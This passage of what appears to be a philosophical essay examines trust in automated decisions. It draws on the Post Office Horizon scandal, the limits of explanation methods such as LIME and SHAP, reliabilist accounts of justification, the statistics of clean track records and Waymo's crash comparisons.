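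A third reply, *Of opaque oracles*, uses the example of AlphaFold2, a program that predicts protein shapes. It argues that scientists who rely on an opaque system need evidence of its reliability, not trust in someone who understands its workings. But the researchers who tested the system do need to be trustworthy.

These replies show that trust doesn't require somebody to understand the whole mechanism, but a weaker form of the evidential claim survives. People who can't test AlphaFold2 themselves still depend on others to have tested it honestly and reported the failures. Anyone who reads an audit is in a similar position, since auditors seldom know how to do the work they audit. The value judgments are still a problem, because an accuracy figure does not determine which errors are worth accepting.

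### Audits that get in the way

O'Neill defends accountability but sharply criticises how institutions practise it. *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (O'Neill, 2002), drawn from her Reith Lectures for the BBC, describes British public services under a growing load of targets, rankings and record-keeping. Officials chose measures that were easy to collect but only loosely connected with good work. A school can rise in the rankings by switching to an examination board that sets easier papers, even if the syllabus is worse. A hospital has a reason to do certain operations first if that shortens its waiting list faster, whatever the medical priorities. Police officers spent so long on the required paperwork that they could prepare fewer cases.

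Such measures damage both functions of accountability because they reward the wrong conduct and mislead outsiders who trust the figures. A regulator of credit agencies could easily make the same mistake. If it measured how many complaints each agency closed within a month, the agencies would learn to close complaints quickly, and an applicant with a complicated error in her file would be worse off.

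O'Neill also notes that polls show public trust declining over the decades in which accountability grew. This is a weaker argument. In the earlier lectures, O'Neill had warned that answers to pollsters are a poor guide to trust, since people who say they distrust hospital consultants are still cross when their operations are delayed. Audits that worked well could also lower trust by exposing scandals.

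Checking may do harm even when the measure is a good one. In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Kosfeld and Falk, 2006), people played a game in pairs. The agent began with 120 points and could give any number of them to the principal, who received two points for each one given. A selfish agent would give nothing. Before the agent chose, the principal could leave the choice open or set a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the version of the game.

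| Minimum the principal could impose | Average given when the principal imposed it | Average given when the principal did not |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 12.2 | 25.1 |
| 10 points | 17.5 | 23.0 |
| 20 points | 25.4 | 26.7 |

Agents gave about half as much when a principal imposed the lowest minimum as when the principal set none. The highest minimum made little difference, because it forced the selfish agents to give more, which offset what the others held back. Most of the agents who reacted badly said they saw control as a sign of distrust.

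Unlike the agents in this game, the agent in the deterrence calculation would have given nothing without a minimum. Real engineers and officials are probably a mixture of the two. Later experiments also suggest that the effect of control depends on how it is imposed. Judd Kessler and Stephen Leider found in 2012 that a minimum often did no harm when both sides had agreed to it. In another experiment, the harm disappeared when the minimum also applied to the principal.

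This applies to the people who work with the software, not to the software itself, which performs no worse when somebody monitors it. An engineer who would have reported a strange result out of pride in her work may report only what a checklist requires once she has to follow one. But the experiment did not test fault detection, and points in a laboratory game are very different from a company's profits, so its result is a reason to design controls carefully but hardly a reason to do without them.

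O'Neill's remedy, which she calls "intelligent accountability", would give institutions some room to govern themselves in ways that suit their work. They would give a substantive account of their successes and failures, not just a set of standard indicators, to independent people with enough time and experience to judge it. Those people would report what they found. By 2009 O'Neill was insisting that the account must also make sense to non-experts, and that an institution can't produce audits for professionals and public relations for everyone else. In the briefing with Bardrick, a banker, she adds that law and regulation are not enough without a culture in which staff check one another and challenge breaches.

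The proposal is attractive, but O'Neill acknowledges that somebody still has to judge whether the judges are independent and competent. She thinks there is no complete answer to the question of who guards the guardians. She tests any scheme by whether it makes conduct more trustworthy and whether it helps people decide whom to trust.

### The Post Office and Horizon

The state-owned British Post Office was answerable to ministers, Parliament and the courts when it began installing Fujitsu's Horizon accounting system in its branches in 1999. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of the branches. Horizon recorded each branch's transactions, calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have, and displayed a shortfall if the subpostmaster had counted less.

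Faults in the Horizon software made accounts show shortfalls when no money was missing. In 2015, a subpostmistress in Scotland was recording a transfer of £8,000 when the screen froze. She pressed the key several more times, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times, which left her £24,000 short on paper.

The Post Office held subpostmasters liable for shortfalls, and many covered them from their savings. The Post Office sued some and prosecuted hundreds for theft, fraud or false accounting. In England and Wales, it could prosecute without involving the police or the state prosecution service. Courts across the UK convicted more than 900 people between 1999 and 2015, about 700 of them in cases the Post Office brought itself. Hyde (2026) writes in *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* that many went to prison, that others suffered bankruptcy, homelessness and the break-up of their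 families, and that some killed themselves.

The courts generally took Horizon's figures as correct. Until 2000, a prosecutor in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed the rule after the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, criticised it as impractical. Judges then returned to an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. Subpostmasters had to find that evidence without access to Fujitsu's records, much as people later had to disprove debts that a computer had calculated under Australia's Robodebt scheme.

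Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Yorkshire, had telephoned the Post Office's helpline dozens of times about his shortfalls. When the Post Office sued him, he had no lawyer at the trial. In 2007 the High Court held that the losses were real and ordered him to pay about £26,000, plus the Post Office's legal costs of about £321,000, and he went bankrupt.

Meanwhile, Fujitsu's engineers were keeping a log of known errors. In 2010 staff from both companies met to discuss a fault that made branch accounts differ from the Post Office's records. A note of the meeting included a warning that if the fault became widely known, it could affect current court cases and give branches grounds to blame Horizon for future losses. In July 2013 a barrister, Simon Clarke, advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer whose evidence it had used in court had failed to disclose faults he knew about. The convicted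 subpostmasters' lawyers did not see that advice until 2020.

A group of 555 claimants, led by the former subpostmaster Alan Bates, won in the High Court in 2019. The judge found that bugs had caused shortfalls and that Fujitsu could alter branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed most of the others by statute in 2024. The public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. It found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could produce errors. The Post Office had still maintained that the system's data were always accurate.

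On 30 November 2026 the Metropolitan Police said that their investigation of the Horizon scandal was focusing on fifteen suspects, according to reports listed in NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News*. The possible offences include perjury and perverting the course of justice. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had separately prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters with the Post Office's support, and Computer Weekly's *'It beggars belief' as DWP 'drags its heels' over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reported in July that the department's review of those cases was running late. The Cabinet Office's *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry* (2026) provides a public dashboard for tracking the inquiry's recommendations.

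### Why the courts did not find the errors

Engineers at Fujitsu could diagnose Horizon's faults and often did, so the system was not essentially opaque. The case therefore met Koskinen's condition that somebody should understand the instrument and be in a position to answer for it. But the subpostmasters had no way to make those engineers answer.

Accountability ran mainly in the other direction, with subpostmasters having to explain their accounts to the Post Office. The Post Office was the supposed victim of the theft and also investigated and prosecuted it, so it had little reason to look for facts that would weaken its own cases. In 2010 a Post Office manager, Rod Ismay, wrote an internal report that argued against an independent review of Horizon. He wrote that the Post Office would have to disclose any review in court, and that if it seemed to doubt its own system, the prosecutions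 would have to stop. He reasoned as though the Post Office had more to lose by admitting an error than by risking its discovery.

The trials did not make faults in Horizon much more likely to be discovered. Many subpostmasters pleaded guilty to false accounting, hoping to avoid a theft charge and prison, so no court examined the software in their cases. Where a defendant did challenge Horizon, the court presumed its figures were correct unless the defendant could prove a fault, so the verdict was weak evidence of whether the software worked. Yet to outsiders each conviction seemed to confirm that Horizon was sound and that subpostmasters were stealing.

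Error correction failed because the complaints stayed separate. Subpostmasters have repeatedly testified that when they rang the helpline, staff told them nobody else was having such problems. Anyone comparing the calls would have seen a pattern. The subpostmasters began to see it themselves after journalists published seven of their stories in 2009.

The Post Office came close to O'Neill's intelligent accountability once, in 2012, when it appointed the forensic accountants Second Sight to examine disputed cases. The firm had the expertise and took the time, and it reported defects in Horizon the following year. But the Post Office was paying for the investigation, and it ended the firm's appointment in 2015. Independence mattered more in this case than room for self-government, which O'Neill also recommends and the Post Office had plenty of.

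Horizon therefore supports the evidential claim only in a qualified form. The existence of a forum is good evidence only if the forum can get at the facts and has some record of finding against the institution. Horizon's errors lasted for years because the people who knew of them did not have to disclose them, and the errors came out when a court with access to the documents examined the software itself. An outsider in 2005 who trusted Horizon because its operator was publicly owned, audited and often in court would have been badly wrong.

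Changing the presumption about computers would address part of this. The Ministry of Justice called for evidence on reform between January and April 2025. It distinguished evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's shortfalls, from material that a device only stores, such as text messages. Returning to the rule before 2000 could burden routine cases, including those that rest on a breathalyser reading. A narrower rule would require whoever relies on a disputed computer record to disclose the system's known faults and say who could have altered the data. Castleton could then have demanded Fujitsu's error log without first proving that it contained anything.

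## What transparency adds

Transparency covers at least four kinds of disclosure, and a person subject to an automated decision can learn very different things from them. A company could call itself transparent if it released either its system's source code or its log of known errors. Fujitsu's error log would probably have helped Lee Castleton more than Horizon's source code, which he could not have read.

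Suppose a bank's program refuses a self-employed baker a loan of €20,000. She doesn't know that her file includes a debt owed by someone else with the same name.

| What the bank discloses | What the baker could learn | What she still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| The program's code and its weights (the numbers that training has set) | An expert could run the program on her data and confirm that it refuses her | Why millions of numbers add up to a refusal |
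| An explanation of the refusal | Her recorded debts were too high for her income, which makes her suspect a mistake | Whether the debts really produced the result |
| How staff built and tested the program | They trained it mostly on the records of salaried employees | Whether it misjudged her |
| Figures on how the program performs in use | 6% of the borrowers who scored just above the cut-off defaulted | Whether she would have repaid |

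The explanation is the most useful of these to her, although a copy of her file would have exposed the error just as well. If the file were correct and the program were bad at judging self-employed people, the description of the training data would help her more. It would give her a case against using the program on people like her, but would not prove that the program was wrong about her. Buijsman (2026) points out in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* that information about a system's goals, performance and biases lets people protest against the system as a whole but leaves them poorly placed to challenge one decision.

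### Whether trust requires an explanation

Many guidelines on AI assume that organisations must earn trust by being transparent. *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics* (Cheon, 2025) gives an argument for this, starting from the philosopher Karen Jones's view that trustworthy people are competent at what we count on them to do and treat our counting on them as a reason to do it. A program cannot treat our counting on it as a reason to act, so Cheon, like Song, looks for trustworthiness in the program together with the people and institutions around it. Applicants expect this arrangement to be fair as well as accurate. Cheon argues that if nobody can find out why the program refused someone, nobody can establish that the refusal was fair, and trust in the arrangement is unwarranted.

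Cheon demands explanations only when programs make morally significant judgments about people. Patients can reasonably take a pill whose mechanism nobody knows, for example, if trials have shown that it is safe and effective. Even when the demand applies, other considerations can outweigh it, such as the greater accuracy of an opaque diagnostic program.

Cheon's argument shows that somebody must be able to check for fairness, but the step from fairness to explanation is doubtful, because explaining outputs is only one way to make that check possible. An auditor can find bias by comparing refusals and defaults across groups, without knowing how the program works, as the philosopher Maya Krishnan has argued. And an explanation of one refusal can look innocent when the overall pattern is unfair.

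In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) go further and argue that understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. Doctors have prescribed paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it relieves pain. To show that understanding is not sufficient, the paper describes a simple and otherwise fair rule for allocating donor organs, which cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. Anyone who understood this rule would trust it less, but that supports transparency, because patients who could not read the rule would go on trusting it when they shouldn't.

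In their briefing, O'Neill and Bardrick call for both trust and mistrust to be well placed, but they doubt that transparency is enough to achieve either, because it only places content in the public domain. This gives institutions some incentive to behave well, but people with little time or knowledge often cannot find, understand or assess the content.

The baker could not understand the program's weights, and even an explanation in plain words might leave her unable to assess the decision. The philosopher Scott Robbins gives the example of an applicant who learns that the bank refused her because her debts were too high relative to her income. She understands this but cannot tell whether the bank's limit is reasonable. Cheon replies that an explanation can be necessary without being enough. This seems right, but then the bank should also give her something to compare the limit with, such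 as other lenders' usual practice.

Disclosure can also help people who never read it. Journalists or a consumer group may study a bank's figures and warn the public, and the baker benefits if she hears the warning. She then depends on their competence and honesty, much as an investor depends on an auditor's.

### Explanations made after the fact

A bank whose model is too complex to follow can use a second program, such as the well-known LIME, to explain the model's outputs. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) describes LIME as varying the inputs, observing how the model's output changes, and fitting a simple formula to the results around one case. The factors with the largest weights in that formula become the explanation.

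The formula may differ a good deal from the model. Suppose, for simplicity, that a model uses only an applicant's debts. It squares the debts in thousands of euros, divides by ten, and refuses anyone who scores above 5. An applicant who owes €10,000 scores 10. Near that point, each €1,000 of debt adds about 2 points, so a straight-line formula implies that she would qualify if she paid off €2,500. But if she does, she scores about 5.6, and the bank refuses her again.

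As Babic and colleagues explain, a straight line can touch a curve at one point but cannot follow it everywhere. For an applicant who owes €20,000, each additional €1,000 adds about 4 points rather than 2. Two people refused by the same model can therefore receive different accounts of how much their debts counted, and neither describes the model's calculation.

Another method, SHAP, divides the credit for an output among the inputs, as two friends might divide a taxi fare. In an example from Babic and colleagues, Alice would pay $10 if she ordered a car alone, and adding Bob would cost another $10. If Bob ordered first, he would pay $15, and adding Alice would cost $5. Averaging over the two orders gives Alice a share of $7.50 and Bob a share of $12.50. These shares add up to the full fare and seem fair, but they don't show who ordered the car. Similarly, SHAP divides the result reasonably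 among the inputs but doesn't show how the model reached it.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects to all such methods. She argues that if an explanation matched the original model completely, it would equal that model, and nobody would need the original. She wants institutions to use models simple enough for people to read. Babic and colleagues favour this where possible, but they doubt that developers can find simple substitutes for models that process images or large amounts of text.

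After-the-fact explanations still have some value. LIME tests how the model behaves, and in the example it identified the right factor and the right direction of change. It went wrong when the applicant used it as a guide to a large change in her debts. A language model asked to justify a refusal may give reasons without running any such test.

### Whether people are any more transparent

People also give unreliable accounts of their own decisions. Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked them to explain their choice. Most did not notice the switch and sincerely gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected.

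In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), Zerilli, Knott and colleagues use similar research to argue that critics hold machines to an unrealistically high standard. A loan officer may turn against a scruffy applicant within seconds and later cite his income as the reason. We ask her for the kind of reasons people give one another, not for an account of what happened in her brain. Zerilli and colleagues think programs can provide equivalent reasons. A car insurer's program might list the factors that raised a driver's premium, or show how much less she would have had to drive at night to get the cheapest rate. They think the standard should rise with the stakes, whether a person or a machine decides. They would probably accept a stricter standard for machines that became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

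Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, breaks the double standard argument into two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent. Hill rejects the second premise, which looks like the weaker one. If a hospital's old wards are dirty and hard to clean, that is no reason to accept dirt in a new ward that the staff could easily keep clean.

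In 2022, Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh similarly argued that we should often ask more of machines because engineers can inspect and change a machine's design, which nobody can do with a judge's brain. Their example is the 2018 crash of a Lion Air Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. To help prevent another crash, investigators needed to know that the aircraft's stabilising software relied heavily on a single sensor, which had failed. The everyday explanation, that the software "believed" the nose was too high and pushed it down, does not help with that.

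They also argue that some programs' outputs can't be explained in everyday terms. An image classifier may depend on a quantity people have no concept for, such as the seventh power of one pixel's value divided by the cube of another's. A list of "reasons" for the output would then be an approximation, with the same problems as LIME's formulas.

Zerilli and colleagues think the people affected by decisions should get everyday reasons. The aircraft example is consistent with this, because crash investigators need the design but the baker would get little from it. The classifier example is more of a problem for them, because some programs may be unable to supply accurate everyday reasons.

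Peters, who later defended the use of opaque AI in science against Koskinen, sees another difference between people and machines. People who give a reason for a decision often hold themselves to it afterwards. A loan officer who tells her colleagues that she refused someone because of his irregular income is under some pressure to treat the next such applicant the same way. Her stated reason may therefore help predict her later decisions, even if it poorly described why she made the first one. LIME's explanation does not influence the model it describes in this way. Peters claims only that holding to stated reasons makes human decisions more transparent in some cases. A bank could promise to apply whatever reason its program gave, but its staff would then have to make sure it kept the promise.

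### Reasons why a decision is correct

In 2026 the philosophers Anantharaman Muralidharan and Julian Savulescu argued that people should demand justifiability from automated decisions instead of transparency. By justifiability they mean that a decision comes with *normative* reasons, which count in favour of an act. Philosophers distinguish these from *motivating* reasons, which move someone to act. Muralidharan and Savulescu imagine pairing an opaque program that makes recommendations with a second program that produces an argument for each one, based on the evidence and the values at stake. The argument need not match how the opaque program reached its output.

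In their main example, a patient called Dave has late-stage cancer. Chemotherapy might give him a few more years, and his doctor, Susan, is inclined to recommend it. The program recommends palliative care. Sharing food with his community is central to Dave's life, and chemotherapy would probably cause nausea and mouth ulcers that would spoil it. Susan has this information but has overlooked its importance.

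The program based its recommendation partly on Dave's ethnicity, which happened to correlate with the relevant facts. If Susan and Dave learned only this, they might reject good advice. Susan would learn what she had missed from an argument about food, even though the program had not used that argument.

Muralidharan and Savulescu add that an argument for a wrong decision must contain an error of fact or reasoning, which an expert may notice. They admit that bad arguments can persuade people, but reply that justifiability is no substitute for reliability, and that people are better at finding mistakes in someone else's argument than at building a sound one from scratch. This is reasonable, but the benefit then depends on how carefully experts read, and a busy doctor may accept a fluent argument without checking it.

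Babic and colleagues, including Savulescu, also defend justifiability, but they are sceptical about automating it. They think deciding which values should prevail requires human moral judgment. They compare justification to the work of an appeals court, which examines whether a trial judge's stated reasons are sound rather than trying to discover her actual motives.

Justifiability is a weaker basis for trust when a decision is correct but was made for a bad reason. Suppose a program refuses a man a loan because he has a foreign surname, and he also has too much debt to ever repay it. The bank can justify the refusal by pointing to his debts. On Muralidharan and Savulescu's view, he has no good ground for challenging it, which is plausible if the only question is whether he should have got the loan. Whether the bank still wronged him is a separate question. But the next applicant with a foreign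 surname may have no debts. Anyone deciding whether to trust the program needs to know that it uses surnames, because that is evidence of how it will treat other people, while the first man's debts show only that his refusal was correct.

Muralidharan and Savulescu could reply that a loan officer would find no good argument for refusing the second applicant and would overrule the program. They also discuss a case where this safeguard fails. A program refuses black applicants with credit scores below 720, but white applicants only if they score below 660. Either cut-off would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everyone, so an officer who sees one file at a time accepts every refusal. They propose that auditors compare the justifications across applicants. They doubt that reading the model would reveal the unfairness, since a program that forecasts repayment accurately may use race, or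 something correlated with it, even when it applies a consistent standard.

Regular audits could well catch the two cut-offs. An auditor could also submit the same application under a different surname to see whether the surname affected the decision, without reading the weights. Muralidharan and Savulescu therefore seem right that outsiders can often do without knowing how a program works inside, but wrong to conclude that the causes of its decisions don't matter. Babic and colleagues concede such an exception for the appeals court, which would want to know if the trial judge had taken a bribe. Even if her verdict was correct, the bribe would be a good reason to review her other cases.

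### Whether explanations improve decisions

Buijsman argues that explainable systems often lead to better outcomes. In high-stakes work, a person usually sees the program's output and then decides, so the program's accuracy improves the result only if that person knows when to follow it. This is a reply to the usual argument for opaque systems, which is that a hospital or bank should use whichever program makes the fewest mistakes, explainable or not.

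People are often bad at judging when to rely on a program's answer. In an experiment by Max Schemmer and colleagues (2023), participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive and then saw the answers of a program that was right 86% of the time. Buijsman reports that they were right in 55.5% of cases without the program's help and 53.9% with it. When they disagreed with the program, they kept their own answer 72% of the time.

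In 2022, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters evaluate 44 job candidates with help from AI. Recruiters with a program that was 85% accurate did worse than those with one that was 75% accurate. They spent less time on the candidates and apparently relied on the program instead of their own judgment.

An explanation would have to help people a great deal for them to make better decisions than a very accurate program makes alone. Suppose a program is right in 90 out of 100 yes-or-no cases, so a loan officer who always follows it is also right 90 times. Each time she overrules it, she gains a correct decision if the program was wrong and loses one if it was right. She does better than the program only if she is more than nine times as likely to overrule a wrong output as a right one. For example, if she overrules 5% of the right outputs, she must overrule more than 45% of the wrong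 ones. If the program were right 75% of the time, she would only need to be more than three times as likely to overrule a wrong output.

Most of the explanations researchers have tested don't seem to help much. In several experiments, showing participants which factors had influenced an output, or which changes would have altered it, improved their decisions little or not at all. In some, participants also got no better at predicting the program's outputs. Buijsman concludes that the explanations gave people no real understanding, so we can learn little from the results about what understanding would do. This is plausible, but it leaves fewer studies to support the case for explanations.

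Some of those studies found that explanations can reduce overreliance on AI. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments with 731 participants, who solved mazes with advice from a simulated AI. On hard mazes, people were less likely to accept wrong advice when explanations made it easier to check. In a 2025 experiment by de Jong and colleagues, partial explanations designed to make people think for themselves also reduced overreliance.

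In a 2024 study by Nicolas Spatola, a chatbot helped people with reasoning puzzles. Participants who saw only its answers relied on it more than those who also saw explanations, and they continued to do so after it began making more mistakes.

A participant can check the answer to a maze or puzzle on the spot. An explanation may help a loan officer much less, because she cannot check whether an applicant will repay. It could still help her notice that the program had used the wrong debts.

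Buijsman also argues that explanations help people correct mistakes over time. An applicant can hardly dispute a bank's reasoning without knowing what it was, and engineers may fix a fault more easily if they know its cause. The cause was easy to guess when Tesla's software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, but many faults are subtler. Buijsman admits that hopes for precise repairs may be partly wishful, since engineers can often do little beyond retraining the system on different data. He also grants that if an opaque system still produces better results despite these problems, outcomes give no reason to reject it.

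He suggests keeping opaque programs away from decisions that need explaining. One health insurer's program scores claims, and the insurer automatically pays those with high scores. An employee examines the rest without AI, so a person whose claim fails can ask someone who knows why. A bank could handle loans the same way. But if its loan officers were worse than the program at judging the remaining applicants, the bank would make more mistakes, even though it could explain its refusals.

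## Whether a good track record is enough

A bank that cannot explain its program's refusals may still have years of figures showing that the program's forecasts usually come true. For a reliabilist, that track record could be enough. Reliabilism, which the American philosopher Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, is the view that a belief is justified if it was produced by a reliable process, meaning one that produces mostly true beliefs. On a clear day you can recognise a barn across a field without knowing how your eyes work. Goldman would say your belief is justified because your eyesight is reliable in such conditions.

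The view suits opaque software, but it is less helpful to someone still deciding whether to trust a system. If SCHUFA's model is reliable, a lender is justified in believing its scores even if the lender has never looked at evidence about them. But both the lender and OQ would want a way to find out whether the model is reliable.

### Signs of reliability

In *Beyond transparency*, the philosopher Juan Durán (2025) defends "computational reliabilism", the view that a person is justified in believing a program's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. By "reliable" he means that the algorithm tends to produce true outputs, not just that it has done so up to now. A program that has been right fifty times may not be reliable in this sense, because the fifty cases may have been easy.

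Durán looks for evidence of this tendency in what he calls reliability indicators. He and Nico Formanek first proposed a list of them for computer simulations, and Durán and Jongsma applied it to medicine in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021). The last two rows of the table come from his 2025 version of the list. An outsider could check all of these indicators for a credit score without seeing the code.

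| Indicator | What it involves | A check on a credit score |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Comparing outputs with answers people already know | Submit invented applicants with an obvious answer, such as one with no income and huge debts |
| Validation | Comparing outputs with what happens in the world | Count how many borrowers at each score default within two years |
| Robustness analysis | Finding out whether a result depends on irrelevant details | Spell the street name differently and see whether the score moves |
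| History of use | Looking at how the same methods have done before | Ask other lenders, including any that gave the method up |
| Expert knowledge | Drawing on people who know the field | Have experienced credit analysts assess the choice of inputs |
| Fit with established knowledge | Connecting the program with accepted theories and findings | Compare the inputs with research on why people default |
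| Open debate | Exposing the results to critics | Read the published criticisms and the company's answers |

Past failures also matter when deciding whether to trust a system. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave patients radiation overdoses in the 1980s because of software faults. Durán notes that its makers had not tested it thoroughly, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup safety mechanism. An inspector could check a new machine for all three problems without reading its code.

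Durán admits he has no general rule for weighing the indicators against one another. A lender therefore cannot use his account to decide what to conclude when a program's forecasts come true but economists distrust its inputs.

Durán insists that accuracy alone is not enough. His main example is a program that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. They used about 1,850 identity photographs, of which about 1,120 showed people with no convictions. The program scored 0.954 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, and Durán treats this as being right about 95% of the time. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the program, it did no better than guessing, so it had apparently found some real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán still denies that its results could justify calling anyone a criminal,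 because the program had no connection with what researchers know about the causes of crime.

A program that is right 95% of the time for one mix of people can be unreliable for another. This matters even to a strict reliabilist, who might reply that a process with that record is reliable whether or not it fits anyone's theory. In Wu and Zhang's sample, about four people in ten had convictions or were wanted by the police. Suppose the program is right about 95% of criminals and 95% of everyone else, and the police use it in a city of 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are criminals. It flags 950 criminals and 4,950 other people, so 84% of the people it flags are not criminals. A reliabilist would have to agree that the police are not justified in believing that someone is a criminal because the program flagged them.

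People can agree that a system's output is reliable and still disagree about what to do. Durán and Jongsma imagine a program that predicts whether a premature baby will develop a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both accept the prediction and are trying to be safe, so more evidence that the program is accurate would not end their disagreement.

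### How much a clean record proves

If surgeons have done a new operation fifty times without a death, the risk of death could still plausibly be as high as 6%. This figure comes from a simple rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995). After *n* operations without a complication, the risk of one could plausibly be as high as 3/*n*.

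The rule comes from finding the failure rate above which a clean record would be surprising. If each trial fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When this chance is 5% and *p* is small, *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. At any higher rate, a clean run of that length would have less than a 5% chance.

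Suppose a benefits office has checked 3,000 of its program's decisions and found no errors. This supports an error rate below 0.1%. An office that makes a million decisions a year could still be making up to 1,000 mistakes. If the check had found a single error, the upper limit on the error rate would rise to about 0.16%.

The calculation assumes that the office notices every error. If it finds out about only one wrong refusal in ten, because most people who lose a benefit don't appeal, then 3,000 decisions with no known error support only the claim that the error rate is below 1%.

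Winkler, Smith and Fryback state in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that the trials must also be independent. If the 3,000 decisions came in 60 batches of 50 almost identical claims, the program has in effect passed only 60 tests, and the bound is 5%.

Showing that a harm is rare takes a very large number of miles. To show that it happens no more than once in 100 million miles, a company would need its cars to drive about 300 million miles without it happening. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock did this calculation for US road deaths, which occurred at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. They found that cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating a death rate of that size to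 within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles. They concluded that test-driving alone could not prove a car safe, and that developers and outside testers would need other methods.

This calculation treats a car as if its mileage were the only thing anyone knew about it. In December 2025, a safety researcher objected to that assumption in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list on system safety. Nobody would develop such a vehicle without many precautions, so the researcher prefers to ask how much clean driving adds to the confidence people already had. This seems right, and it fits Durán's view that a track record is one indicator among several. The researcher still thinks such calculations are a useful check on overconfident claims. The calculations assume that nothing changes from one mile to the next, so a claim that fails even under that assumption is too optimistic.

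### Driverless cars and human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, almost as many as Kalra and Paddock asked for. The company compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It reports 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone (about 3 instead of 58) and 82% fewer that caused any injury (about 180 instead of 1,020).

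Waymo calculates crash rates for human drivers from police crash records and traffic estimates for the counties where it operates. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most. It also raises the human count of injury crashes, because drivers fail to report about a third of them, but doesn't do this for serious crashes. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues published the method in a peer-reviewed journal article, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), when the cars had driven 56.7 million miles.

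The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, did its own analysis, covering fewer miles. Its researchers took the crash reports that companies had sent to the federal regulator, removed duplicates, and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles.

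| | Waymo | IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 |
| Crashes serious enough to report to the police | – | 68% fewer than human drivers |
| Crashes with any injury | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | 95% fewer | – |
| San Francisco | 90% fewer injury crashes | 35% fewer police-reportable crashes |
| Austin | 84% fewer injury crashes | 4% more police-reportable crashes, from a small sample |

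The two sets of figures agree closely on injuries overall. They look very different for San Francisco, partly because they cover different crashes in different years. Waymo also adjusts for where its taxis drive, which may add to the difference because people crash more often in dense parts of a city.

The combined evidence is strong that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than average human drivers do on the same streets. It doesn't show that the cars are safer than a sober, alert driver, because the average includes drunk and exhausted drivers. None of the cities studied gets much snow. Waymo also says its cars have not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison of deaths alone.

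Most of Waymo's analysis also pools every version of its software. People cause 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so to show from driving alone that a new version causes fewer, Waymo would need it to drive about 14 million miles without one. Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week, so this might take only a few weeks. The same proof for deaths would take hundreds of millions of miles, and engineers would probably have changed the software again by then. Waymo decides whether a new version is ready from tests it runs before release, without waiting for either proof.

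### Rare but serious errors

Paul Humphreys, whose idea of essential opacity Koskinen used, thought reliabilism was the wrong theory for programs of this kind. In a 2020 talk, he argued that one terrible mistake can be enough to stop us calling a program reliable, even if such mistakes are too rare to affect its accuracy figures. Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025) illustrates the argument with a facial recognition program that almost always identifies suspects correctly but then places the wrong person at the scene of a crime.

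Part of the problem is that an overall accuracy figure combines trivial errors with disastrous ones. Even counting them separately can leave the rate of disastrous errors uncertain. If a face-recognition program has never implicated an innocent person in 3,000 cases, its true rate of doing so could still be as high as one in a thousand by the 3/*n* rule, however rarely it makes smaller mistakes.

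An absurd error can also reveal how a program has been getting its answers right. In a well-known demonstration, a program that sorted photographs of huskies and wolves was relying on the snow in the background, so it took a husky in the snow for a wolf. This is reason to doubt that the program's earlier successes are good evidence of how it would do on photographs taken in summer. Humphreys therefore seems right that some errors matter more than their number suggests. But a single wrong output caused by a passing electrical fault wouldn't reveal how the program usually gets its answers, so he goes too far if he thinks that every serious error should end our confidence.

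Durán uses a similar distinction in his reply, where he proposes running the program again under similar conditions. If the same serious error recurs, bad luck is a very unlikely explanation, and people should look for a fault in the program. If the error was a random slip, they can keep their confidence. This test is of limited help because most programs give the same output for the same input, so they will repeat nearly all their mistakes.

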